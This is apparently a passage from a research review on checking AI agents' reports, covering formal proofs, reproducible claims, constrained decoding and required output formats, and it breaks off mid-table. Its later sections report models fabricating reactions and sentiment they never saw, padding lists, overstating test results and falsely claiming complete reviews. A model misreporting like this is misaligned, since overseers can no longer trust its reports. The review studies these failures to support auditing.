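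The agents also defined many intermediate concepts. A bad definition among these can't weaken the final theorem, because the kernel checks the whole proof down to the axioms, but it could mislead someone who cites an intermediate result. The agents proved the theorems they named after Ribet, Wiles and Mazur only in the restricted forms they needed, and the project's documentation warns readers not to cite them as the general theorems.

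The agents' ordinary English reports also mattered. The platform they used checked each theorem separately and marked the final one "Proved" before anyone had checked the proof as a whole. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes an update in which an agent told readers to call the theorem "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". This is a very good report because it states both the claim and its limit clearly. But Claude chose most of the excerpts in this account, so they are poor evidence of how often the agents were this careful.

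In October, the company Axiom Math finished a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by its staff, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) notes that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves it by another route.

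The statement of this theorem is much harder to audit than Fermat's because it has to describe every group on the list, which takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. It calls Axiom's success in proving the theorem by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group and left a real one off the list, the theorem would be false. But if a definition was too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and the agents could still prove it.

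How much an auditor has to read therefore depends on the statement and its definitions. The length of the proof mainly affects how much computation is needed to check it.

An auditor also has to compare the formal theorem with the claim in the paper. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October, many with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that have it does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but someone who reads only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could assume that it does.

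A formal proof may differ from the written one even when the theorems match. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's result that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Lean proof of the formal theorem is still valid, but checking it provides no assurance about the written argument, because an AI translator can repair or replace a faulty step. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and an auditor can often ask the author what a sentence means.

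### Does formal notation expose errors that prose hides?

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue that grading only final answers hides bad reasoning, because models sometimes reach the right answer through invalid steps. They tested 24 models on 15 tasks, including writing proofs, checking them and filling in gaps. Most of the tasks use NDL, a notation for propositional logic simple enough to explain in a short prompt. In such a notation, each step must follow from earlier lines by a permitted rule.

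An agent might write, "The 2 tests were skipped, which is what happens when the database is down, so the database was down." The conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow, because pytest can skip tests for other reasons. If D is "the database was down" and S is "the tests were skipped", the agent has inferred D from "if D then S" and S. No rule of logic permits that step, so a checker would reject it.

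The researchers' checker ignores small slips in notation and finds the first substantive error. This separates models that can't plan a proof from those that plan well but make mistakes writing it down. Many models had good strategies but executed them unreliably. They also often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same steps in isolation. An auditor could therefore break a long argument into steps and have a model judge each one separately.

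On one proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. These three models, all from 2025, had scored within four points of each other on MATH 500, a popular test of final answers. Checking proofs instead of final answers may explain part of the difference, but the two tests also use different kinds of problems. To isolate the effect of notation, researchers would have to have the same arguments written in prose, controlled English and logic, and count the errors reviewers find in each version.

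Axiom's list of errors is stronger evidence that formal notation exposes mistakes, because the errors had remained in published articles for decades. But Axiom's agents also had to work through every step, which would probably have uncovered some errors whatever notation they used.

Machines could in principle check claims in controlled English too, since software can translate Attempto sentences into logic. But controlled English is harder to specify, and Kuhn rated Attempto two points below propositional logic for simplicity. Each additional grammar rule gives auditors more to learn and models another rule they can break.

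This argument is weaker for realistic reports. Propositional logic is simple partly because it can state so little, and the more expressive first-order logic rates only one point above Attempto for simplicity. A developer would also have to define terms like "test" and "passed" in either language. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use symbols with no meaning so that models can't rely on what they know. This suits a test of reasoning, but it also removes the risk of mistranslation. Their results therefore support using formal notation to check steps, but don't show whether it helps people understand what a report claims. A version in controlled English next to the formal one might help with that.

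### Claims an auditor can repeat

No one can prove from axioms that a program passed its tests on a particular day, but an agent can often report a result in a form that lets the auditor reproduce it.

| What the agent supplies | What the auditor does | What a match establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Lean proof | Rebuilds it with a trusted copy of the statement | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement is the one the reader wanted |
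| A command and its exit code | Runs the command again | The command gives the same code on the auditor's machine | Whether the command tests the right thing |
| A file and its hash | Computes the hash again | The file has not changed since someone computed the hash | Whether the contents are accurate |
| "I read all 240 files" | Looks at the log | The repeat method does not apply | Whether the log is complete |

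A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. With a modern method, changing the file in any way almost certainly changes the hash. If the software around an agent records the hash of a log as soon as the session ends, an auditor can later recompute it to tell whether anyone has edited the log since. If the agent could edit the log and then compute the hash itself, a matching hash would not reveal the edits.

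The last row shows the main limit of this method. An auditor can rerun a command to get evidence about the software, but can't tell whether the agent read the files by reading them again. The false claims of complete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' experiment were about past actions, so an auditor would still need a log to catch them.

Repeating the check also takes time and computing power. Xena reports that an attempt to build the Fermat proof ran out of memory and that the build needed a machine with 96 cores. According to Anthropic, a clean build takes almost six hours on such a machine. Xena also describes running the build in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files.

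The agent has to specify the software versions too. When the Fermat team moved to a newer version of Lean and mathlib, they had to change 26% of the proof files. A failed rerun on the wrong version would not mean that the original claim was false. Tests that depend on the time, the network or random numbers can also give different results when rerun, even if the original report was accurate.

### Why passing tests is not enough

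A passing test shows that a program gave an acceptable result for one input. Developers choose the inputs and decide which results to accept, and they can get either wrong.

In the shop example, a developer might add a test that submits the same order twice and checks that the database holds no more than one copy. A program that saves no orders would pass. The developer could require exactly one copy, but the program might still save the wrong price, or fail when two customers order at the same moment. An agent's report that "all tests passed" would be true in each case, and rerunning the tests would confirm it.

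A formal proof can cover every possible input, but it must start from a formal statement of what the program should do. The program that saves nothing leaves the database empty, so "No order appears twice" is true of it and a kernel would accept the proof. The proof may also be about a mathematical definition of the program that differs from the software customers use. In the case Trail of Bits found, a theorem about the text-cutting function's logical definition would have been correct, but the compiled function returned something else.

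Auditors can catch some of these problems by trying the requirement on cases with a known answer. A developer who runs the new test on a program that saves nothing will see the test pass and realize it is too weak. The same method works for formal statements. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture looks plausible, but working it out for 20 gives 3 and 3, which do not add up to 20.

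## Does a required format make models less capable?

A restricted language makes reports easier to check, but it would not be worth using if models did worse work when writing in it. Developers can impose such a language by describing it in the prompt and relying on the model to comply, or by using constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format.

### How constrained decoding works

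A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Software then picks the next token, either at random according to these probabilities or by taking the most probable one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the software picks. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero (masking), then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again (renormalization).

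Suppose an agent has to report the result of a security scan that crashed halfway. The model gives the single tokens "unknown", "positive" and "negative" probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, but the schema permits only "positive" and "negative". The mask removes "unknown", and renormalization raises the other two probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. If the software always takes the most probable token, the entry will be "positive" every time, and it will look the same as one from a model that had strong evidence.

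The sum of 0.30 is a useful warning that most of the probability was on something the schema doesn't permit. The software computes this sum anyway, so a developer who runs the model could save it next to the entry. It isn't a reliable measure of doubt, though, because it would also be low if the most probable token had been "Positive" with a capital letter. And if the prompt tells the model that it has only two choices, the probabilities may shift to those choices before the mask applies, in which case the sum would be high even though the scan still crashed.

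For longer answers, the software repeats the procedure at every step. Let Z₁ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at the first step, Z₂ the total at the second, and so on. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, derive the probability of a whole answer that fits the format:

```
P(answer, with mask) = P(answer, without mask) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)
```

An answer that breaks the format has a probability of zero. The scan example has only one step and Z₁ is 0.30, so the probability of "positive" is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67.

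Masking can change which permitted answer is the most likely, because the product in the formula can differ from one answer to another. Suppose a schema permits only "all passed" and "not checked", but the model's most probable answer is "all but 2 passed". The first token is "all" with probability 0.70 or "not" with probability 0.30. After "all", the next token is "but" with probability 0.90 or "passed" with probability 0.10. After "not", it is always "checked". The mask blocks neither first token, because both can begin a permitted answer, but after "all" it allows only "passed". Masking therefore raises the probability of "all passed" from 0.07 to 0.70, while "not checked" stays at 0.30.

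| Answer | No mask | Invalid answer discarded, the rest rescaled | Step-by-step mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all but 2 passed" | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| "not checked" | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| "all passed" | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.70 |

The model's own probabilities make "not checked" about four times as likely as "all passed", but the mask makes "all passed" more than twice as likely as "not checked". The mask has removed the qualification from a statement because it tests only whether the text so far could still become valid, not how likely that is.

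Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate the same distortion with strings of five binary digits. Their format permits 17 strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. A model that assigns all strings equal probability should write 00000 once in 17 times, but with masking it does so half the time. The researchers correct for this by training a small program to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid answer, then multiplying the token's probability by that estimate. In the example above, the ideal estimates are 0.10 for "all" and 1 for "not", which restore the 0.19 and 0.81. In their tests, the best versions of this correction reduced the distortion to between a fifth and a quarter of its size under plain masking and took at most 25% longer. No such correction can bring back the "unknown" in the scan example unless the schema permits it.

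### The dispute over reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), by Tam, Wu and colleagues, started a debate about how required formats affect reasoning. They gave models reasoning and classification tasks and varied how strictly the answer had to follow a format such as JSON, which writes data as named fields. They tried nine versions of each prompt to account for the effects of wording. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with the standard deviation across prompts in parentheses.

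| Model | Ordinary text | JSON, any fields | JSON, required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 (0.8) | 89.7 (0.3) | 89.2 (1.5) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 (0.8) | 87.0 (0.2) | 23.4 (22.9) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 (3.1) | 74.7 (1.1) | 49.3 (12.0) |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 (0.9) | 64.7 (2.2) | 48.9 (6.7) |

Three of the four models lost a lot of accuracy when they had to fill in particular fields. The large standard deviations show that accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt. Some of the loss may have come from formatting errors rather than worse reasoning, since 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on this test were too malformed for software to read.

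Another task was to join the last letters of four names. GPT-3.5 Turbo did especially badly on it in JSON mode, a provider's setting that produces valid JSON. In every response, the model put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before doing any reasoning.

On classification tasks, however, JSON mode often matched or beat ordinary text. With JSON mode, Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that a limited set of answers leaves less room for error. Many fields in an audit form also have a limited set of answers, such as whether a test passed, failed or did not run.

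The company .txt, which makes the constrained decoding library Outlines, objected in November 2024. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the prompts for text and JSON were not comparable. One JSON prompt for the letters task included the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt wrote a better prompt with a worked example and reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was slightly higher with the constraint than without it on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on the letters task, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects.

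Kurt's criticism of the prompts is convincing, but his new results are weak evidence that constraints improve reasoning. The company sells this technology, he reported no variances, and the four-percentage-point difference on the letters task is six questions out of 150. His evidence about scoring is stronger. When he rescored one set of recorded answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used to find the answers, and 61% with a looser pattern. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, similarly got scores from 55% to 90% by applying three extraction rules to the same text. Researchers comparing formats can easily mistake a problem with extracting the answers for a problem with the model's reasoning.

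*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question mathematically. A form might ask whether the function that saves orders ever calls the payment code, directly or through other functions, and accept only "yes" or "no". To answer, the agent has to follow chains of calls. Computer scientists call this problem st-connectivity, which means determining whether any path leads from point s to point t.

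A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation for each token. If the format permits only a finite set of answers and no reasoning, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by circuits of fixed depth. St-connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one given point to another, is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals a larger class called NL, and theorists widely believe the two classes differ. A suitable model that can write down intermediate steps can carry out any computation for as many steps as it writes tokens. Banerjee and colleagues therefore recommend a grammar (the rules that define the permitted output) that allows reasoning first and the restricted answer afterwards.

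The proof shows that for some questions, no amount of training would make a bare yes-or-no field reliable for every input. It concerns inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't show that a model will fail to trace calls through ten functions. It also doesn't apply to an agent that reasons freely before it fills in the form.

### Prompt or decoder?

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, they gave six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters the same prompts with and without a mask that enforced the format. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant effect, 36 showed it without the mask.

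The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, as intended. But accuracy was 61.5% for free text, 57.3% for formatted output without the mask, and 55.7% with it. Lee and colleagues think models reason less when they write in a format. Of the formatted answers, 71% were shorter than the free-text ones, and right answers most often became wrong where the length had changed the most.

Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. They tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and used an eleventh, with 32 billion, only to extract answers. They distinguished two kinds of constraint. A format constraint only makes the answer readable by software, while a validity constraint also rules out answers that can't be right. On the letters task, for example, the validity constraint requires exactly four letters. The table gives accuracy on this task with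 the standard deviation across prompts. In the first three columns of results, the model reasons in free text and then writes its answer in JSON. In the last, it reasons inside the JSON.

| Model | No constraint | Format only | Format and validity | Both, reasoning inside JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 ± 5.4 | 53.6 ± 5.4 | 71.0 ± 3.8 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 ± 4.1 | 42.6 ± 4.0 | 56.6 ± 4.4 | 43.8 ± 2.2 |
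| Qwen3 8B | 72.0 ± 4.9 | 72.0 ± 4.9 | 76.4 ± 5.6 | 79.6 ± 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6 ± 0.9 | 87.6 ± 0.9 | 92.8 ± 0.9 | 88.9 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9 ± 0.8 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 95.7 ± 0.3 | 93.3 ± 0.5 |

The format constraint made almost no difference here, and the validity constraint helped every model, by up to 17.4 points for Llama 3 8B. Llama did very badly when it reasoned inside JSON, but the newer Qwen models did well. The format constraint appeared to help far more in other comparisons. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 87% on GSM8K with both constraints, but the scorers had rejected valid JSON wrapped in the usual code markers. A more tolerant program would have accepted many of those answers.

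The researchers also prove that a mask can't lower a model's expected accuracy if the prompt, the required format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the correct answer fits the constraint. The proof follows from the formula for whole answers. Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by their product can't lower the probability of a permitted answer.

The assumption about the correct answer matters most for audits. In the scan example, the mask raises the chance of a correct entry from 0.20 to 0.67 if the right answer is "positive", but lowers it from 0.70 to zero if the right answer is "unknown". The theorem also treats "unknown" as equivalent to any other wrong answer when the truth is "positive". The mask then raises the chance of the false entry "negative" from 0.10 to 0.33, and an auditor may much prefer "unknown" to a false result.

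Validity constraints can also hide mistakes from an auditor. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, a model correctly listed the last letters o, y, a and a, but then gave its answer as "oya". The constraint forced it to add a fourth letter, which made the answer right. In an audit form, a rule that limits the number of passed tests to the 43 that exist would stop an agent from entering 57. The agent would have to enter a smaller number, which might also be wrong, and the auditor would never see the 57. It may be better to let the agent write freely in such a field and check the number afterwards.

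Verma disputes that the prompt causes most of the loss, in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". The decoder's share does vary between models. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, enforcing the format nearly doubled OLMo 3 7B's average loss, from 3.5 points to 6.7, but slightly reduced Nemotron 3 Nano's, from 4.9 to 4.3. Engineers need to know the cause to reduce the loss, but an auditor who requires the format has to accept the whole loss, whatever its cause.

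### Valid reports with wrong contents

For the smallest models, a mask can replace format errors with wrong answers in a valid format, which are harder to notice. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple logic, arithmetic and text problems. Enforcing an answer-only schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and a developer who checked only for format errors would have missed all of them. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with the schema.

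Ray's other test is closer to filling in a report, because the model mostly had to copy facts into fields. The model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, turned meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, 91.5% of the 200 entries were correct. When software enforced the schema, only 48.0% were correct, though all 200 entries were valid both times. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length. For example, a user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model booked 180 minutes with the right person, date and topic.

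This could not happen under the assumptions of Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, so at least one assumption must have failed. A schema can fix details such as spacing or field order. The model's usual text may have been valid JSON but differed in these details, in which case the mask would have forced the model into a format it doesn't usually produce. Whatever the cause, a developer should compare the contents of reports before and after turning on enforcement.

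*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also reports a gap between valid structure and correct meaning, and the gap varies with model size. A required format isn't always harmful. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints that matched the target helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

Developers can sometimes get valid output without constrained decoding. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, gave GPT-4o a short prompt asking for JSON. The model solved 95.7% of GSM8K problems, but a strict parser rejected every answer because of code markers around the JSON. After another model rewrote the prompt over several rounds, 95.2% of answers were both correct and valid. A few lines of code to strip the markers would also have solved the problem. On three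 smaller models, rewritten prompts made 84% to 87% of answers correct and valid, while constrained decoding never exceeded 53% and took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as unconstrained answers.

### Larger and newer models

Requiring a format hurts the performance of better models less. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano when the prompt asked for a format. Grok and GPT-5.4 nano improved on logic puzzles, where the required fields seemed to make them reason more systematically.

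Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a required format harms performance only when a task already takes most of a model's capacity. In the paper's experiments, models received a long prompt with instructions to fill in a detailed JSON form, which had fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. Software did not enforce the form.

| Model | Test | Free reasoning | Detailed JSON form |
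|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Hard competition math | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hard competition math | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hard competition math | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AIME (harder competition math) | 96.2% | 91.0% |

A long prompt in ordinary prose that asked for the same analysis lowered Haiku's score by only 8 points, so most of its loss came from the form. However, about half of Haiku's JSON answers had hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0%. The lower limit probably explains much of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues, who used simpler forms and found no loss in the same model. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, and a higher one did not improve its score.

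The result for Opus 4.7 is based on few questions. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that is not statistically significant. It also lost 4.0 points on a test of graduate-level science, which is not significant either. The combined result is significant, but Fan combined the two tests after seeing the data. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it starts its answer, the loss on AIME shrank to 2.3 points. Sonnet's good result is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the detailed form, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, while its other scores barely changed. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how the provider was running the model, but a developer who relied on the form would still have gotten the lower scores.

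A model that handles JSON well can still perform poorly in another format. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on math when software enforced XML, another common data format, but only about 3 when the prompt asked for XML without enforcement. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," and its outputs still passed every format check. Models will probably have had little or no training in a newly invented reporting language.

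None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so they don't show how much a required format hurts the newest models. The loss is probably small on ordinary tasks. The tests also overstate the loss for most reports, because the model had to solve a problem and fill in the form at the same time. An agent has usually finished the work before it writes a report, so the format can affect only the judgments it still has to make, such as whether 41 passing tests are enough to call a bug fixed.

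### Many rules at once

No mask can enforce a rule such as "be specific in a warning", so a language like Simplified Technical English depends on the model following written instructions. Models follow one or two instructions well, but the chance of a mistake grows with each added rule. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and twelve rules for a short text and used a program to check whether they followed each one. The rules included avoiding a certain letter, using certain words and writing an exact number of paragraphs.

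Averaged over all models, a model given k rules obeyed any given rule in about 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1) of cases, which is 41% at eight rules. The models obeyed all eight at once in only 5.7% of texts. The share of texts that obeyed every rule fell below half at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the best model, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

Vasileva found that the failures were nearly independent, so a given model's success rates roughly multiply. If a model followed each of the 53 writing rules of Simplified Technical English 99% of the time, independently, it would follow all of them in 59% of reports. At 95% per rule, it would do so in 7%.

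Models may do better with controlled English than these percentages suggest, because Vasileva's rules were arbitrary, whereas many rules for technical English describe ordinary good writing. The type of rule also matters. With each added rule, rules about the structure of the whole text lost twice as large a share of their original success rate as rules about words did, so a list of banned words should be easier to obey than a limit on the number of sentences.

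Asking models to plan first made no difference, and letting them correct their text or take the best of five attempts helped them handle only one or two more rules. A reporting language that relies on instructions should therefore have few rules, and a program should check as many of them as possible. If a language has a formal grammar, as Attempto does, a mask could enforce that grammar however many rules it contains.

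### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The researchers disagree about what causes the losses, but most recommend letting the model reason before it has to follow the format. Developers can do this in several ways, which leave different records for an auditor.

| Arrangement | Effect on accuracy | What the auditor can read |
|---|---|---|
| A reasoning field before the answer field | GPT-4o scored 59% on hard math with a reasoning field and 17% with only an answer field (Fan) | The reasoning and the entry, in one form |
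| A free answer, then a second pass that fills in the form | Significantly better in 42 of 72 comparisons, worse in 2 (Lee and colleagues) | Two texts, if the developer keeps the first |
| Free writing, then a switch to constrained decoding | Within five points of the second pass on the letters task (Nguyen and colleagues) | One text that starts as prose and ends as a form |
| Hidden reasoning before the form | Significantly better in 43 of 72 comparisons, worse in 11 (Lee and colleagues) | Only the form, unless the provider shows the reasoning |

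A reasoning field is the simplest option to add. It has to come before the answer, because a model that writes the answer first can use the field only to justify that answer. The auditor gets an explanation next to the entry, but the explanation can be as vague as any other prose. The field also works badly for some small models, such as Llama, which scored 2% on the letters task. More fields are not necessarily better, since Haiku scored 90% with a single reasoning field and 55% with the detailed form.

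**A second pass** avoids this problem because the model doesn't see the format until it has answered. In Fan's experiments, a similar approach within a single response recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. A second pass takes more tokens and time, and the conversion can introduce mistakes, as Tam and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B. The auditor can look for mistakes by comparing the two texts.

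If a model fills in the form in a second pass, using only an agent's free-text report, it will have to guess or enter "not reported" in many fields, because such reports leave out most of an agent's actions. It would do better with access to the agent's log.

**Switching modes** gives similar results in a single pass. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger, such as the token that would normally end its answer, and constrained decoding then generates the form. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens. On GSM8K, it scored higher than the second pass for all nine models compared, though by less than three points. The auditor sees the prose and the form in the order the model wrote them, and the two can disagree, as with the model that listed four letters and answered with three.

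Banerjee and colleagues let the model write prose but make it follow the grammar whenever it writes a formula. This can also restrict the reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports that their grammar had no symbol for rounding, so models wrongly used a permitted symbol that cuts off the decimals. An agent whose vocabulary included "passed" but not "passed on the second attempt" might make a similar substitution.

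**Hidden reasoning** improved accuracy the most in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, by an average of 9.2 points, but it harmed more cases than the second pass did, mainly on logic puzzles. It did not help with writing quality, which fell when models had to write in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. It can also use up the token limit before the model reaches its answer, as happened when Verma gave Qwen3 8B a total of 256 tokens. An auditor who receives only the form can't tell whether the model considered an objection and left it out. Developers can save the reasoning where the provider makes it available, although it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

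## What happens when only the report format changes

Reasoning tests measure whether a model can still find the right answer in a required format. An auditor also needs to know what a model writes when it has no answer, because an agent that skipped a check has to fill in the same form as one that ran it. In several experiments from 2026, models received the same evidence but had to report it in different ways.

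### Questions the evidence can't answer

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models about things they could not know. One kind of input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted, so any specific description was a fabrication. Each model received the same posts and the same question with three answer formats:

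1. Free prose of two to four sentences.
2. A JSON schema with an escape value in every field, either "insufficient_evidence" or an empty entry.
3. A JSON schema with no escape values. One field accepted only listed sentiments, another required a minimum number of themes, and a third required a representative reaction.

The prompt described the schema but software did not enforce it, so a model could still refuse. The table shows how often each model fabricated an answer, mostly over 40 trials per format.

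| Model | Free prose | Schema with escape values | Schema without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

In prose, GPT-5.5 almost always pointed out it had no replies to describe. With the third format, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Haiku avoided fabrication by refusing to fill in the form in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. A program that expects JSON would treat these refusals as errors, but an auditor would at least know something was missing.

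Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination. GPT-5.5's results fit this well, but nine of the 13 models already fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form could not raise their rates much. The last column also partly measures how well models follow the required format, because a schema without escape values forces them to pick a sentiment, and every answer that does so counts as a fabrication.

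Usman also gave models 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. Without escape values, how often GPT-5.5 invented an answer depended on what the field let it write. It invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 tickets, for example by reporting "frustrated" after reading that the ticket had high priority. It invented complaints in 3 tickets. It never invented a quote, because that field accepted text and it could write "no quote available".

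None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the customers. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which software could read if a developer planned for it. When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models were not refusing every request. Sonnet invented a crowd's opinion in 90% of trials but a customer's in none, so a developer can't assume that a model that is honest on one form will be honest on another.

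### Do models use escape values?

Escape values worked best for GPT-5.5 and Opus, which rarely fabricated in prose anyway. In a further test, Usman used constrained decoding to enforce the schema on five small open models. The schema included escape values, without which constrained decoding would have forced an answer. In 200 trials, the models never used one for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. They used one 12 times for the level of controversy, after inventing answers for the rest of the form. Usman interprets this as models avoiding escape values wherever using one would mean giving up an answer, though the counts alone can't establish why.

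Barali and Paudel (2026) had more success with escape values in *Padding to k*. They gave eight open models 558 real documents and asked for a list, such as all the requests in an email. Sometimes the schema required more entries than the document contained. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, the sentence after it, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

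| Schema | Lists with more entries than the document had true items |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum in the prompt, not enforced | 55.4% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" permitted | 51.0% |

All eight models added fewer false entries when they could write "N/A", although the two smallest still added some to 83% and 90% of their lists. The prompt also told the models to use "N/A" when information was unavailable, which may have helped. When a document contained no true items and software required at least one entry, permitting "N/A" lowered the share of answers with a false entry from 82.4% to 30.0%, slightly below the rate with no minimum.

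Automatic retries made padding worse by leading Qwen3.5-9B to replace honest answers with false ones. Some software rejects an answer that breaks the schema and sends it back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel tried this on lists that were shorter than the minimum. The share of Qwen3.5-9B's short lists with more entries than the correct answer rose from 10.0% before the retry to 69.0% afterwards.

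Telling models that a shorter list was fine removed the padding effect on average, but they then missed 24.3% of the true items instead of 17.0%. An audit form that requires at least three limitations or three checks would probably cause padding too. Agents could satisfy it with trivial entries, and an auditor would have to work out which ones mattered.

### Instructions compared with forms

Telling a model not to guess did not reliably prevent fabrication when the schema had no escape values. In an earlier version of Usman's task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. But when Usman gave six models the instruction with this schema, four of them, including GPT-5.5, fabricated as often as before. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it left every field empty, and Opus rarely fabricated with or without the instruction.

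This test had only ten trials per model, and the prose figures come from a different version of the task, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much protection the schema removes. But the result makes sense, because the instruction and the schema contradicted each other and a model could obey only one of them. A developer who has tested an instruction with prose reports should test it again after introducing a form.

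In another experiment, requiring models to fill in a form worked much better than instructing them to disclose limitations. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks. In each task, the model received a user's request and the record of a tool that had failed, such as a crashed test run or a missing attachment, and had to reply to the user. The researchers compared three prompts. The first asked for an accurate and helpful reply. The second also prohibited unsupported claims and told the model to disclose the limitation. The third required four fields: STATUS, EVIDENCE, LIMITATION and NEXT ACTION.

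| Outcome over 3,600 replies | Ordinary prompt | Instruction | Four-field form |
|---|---|---|---|
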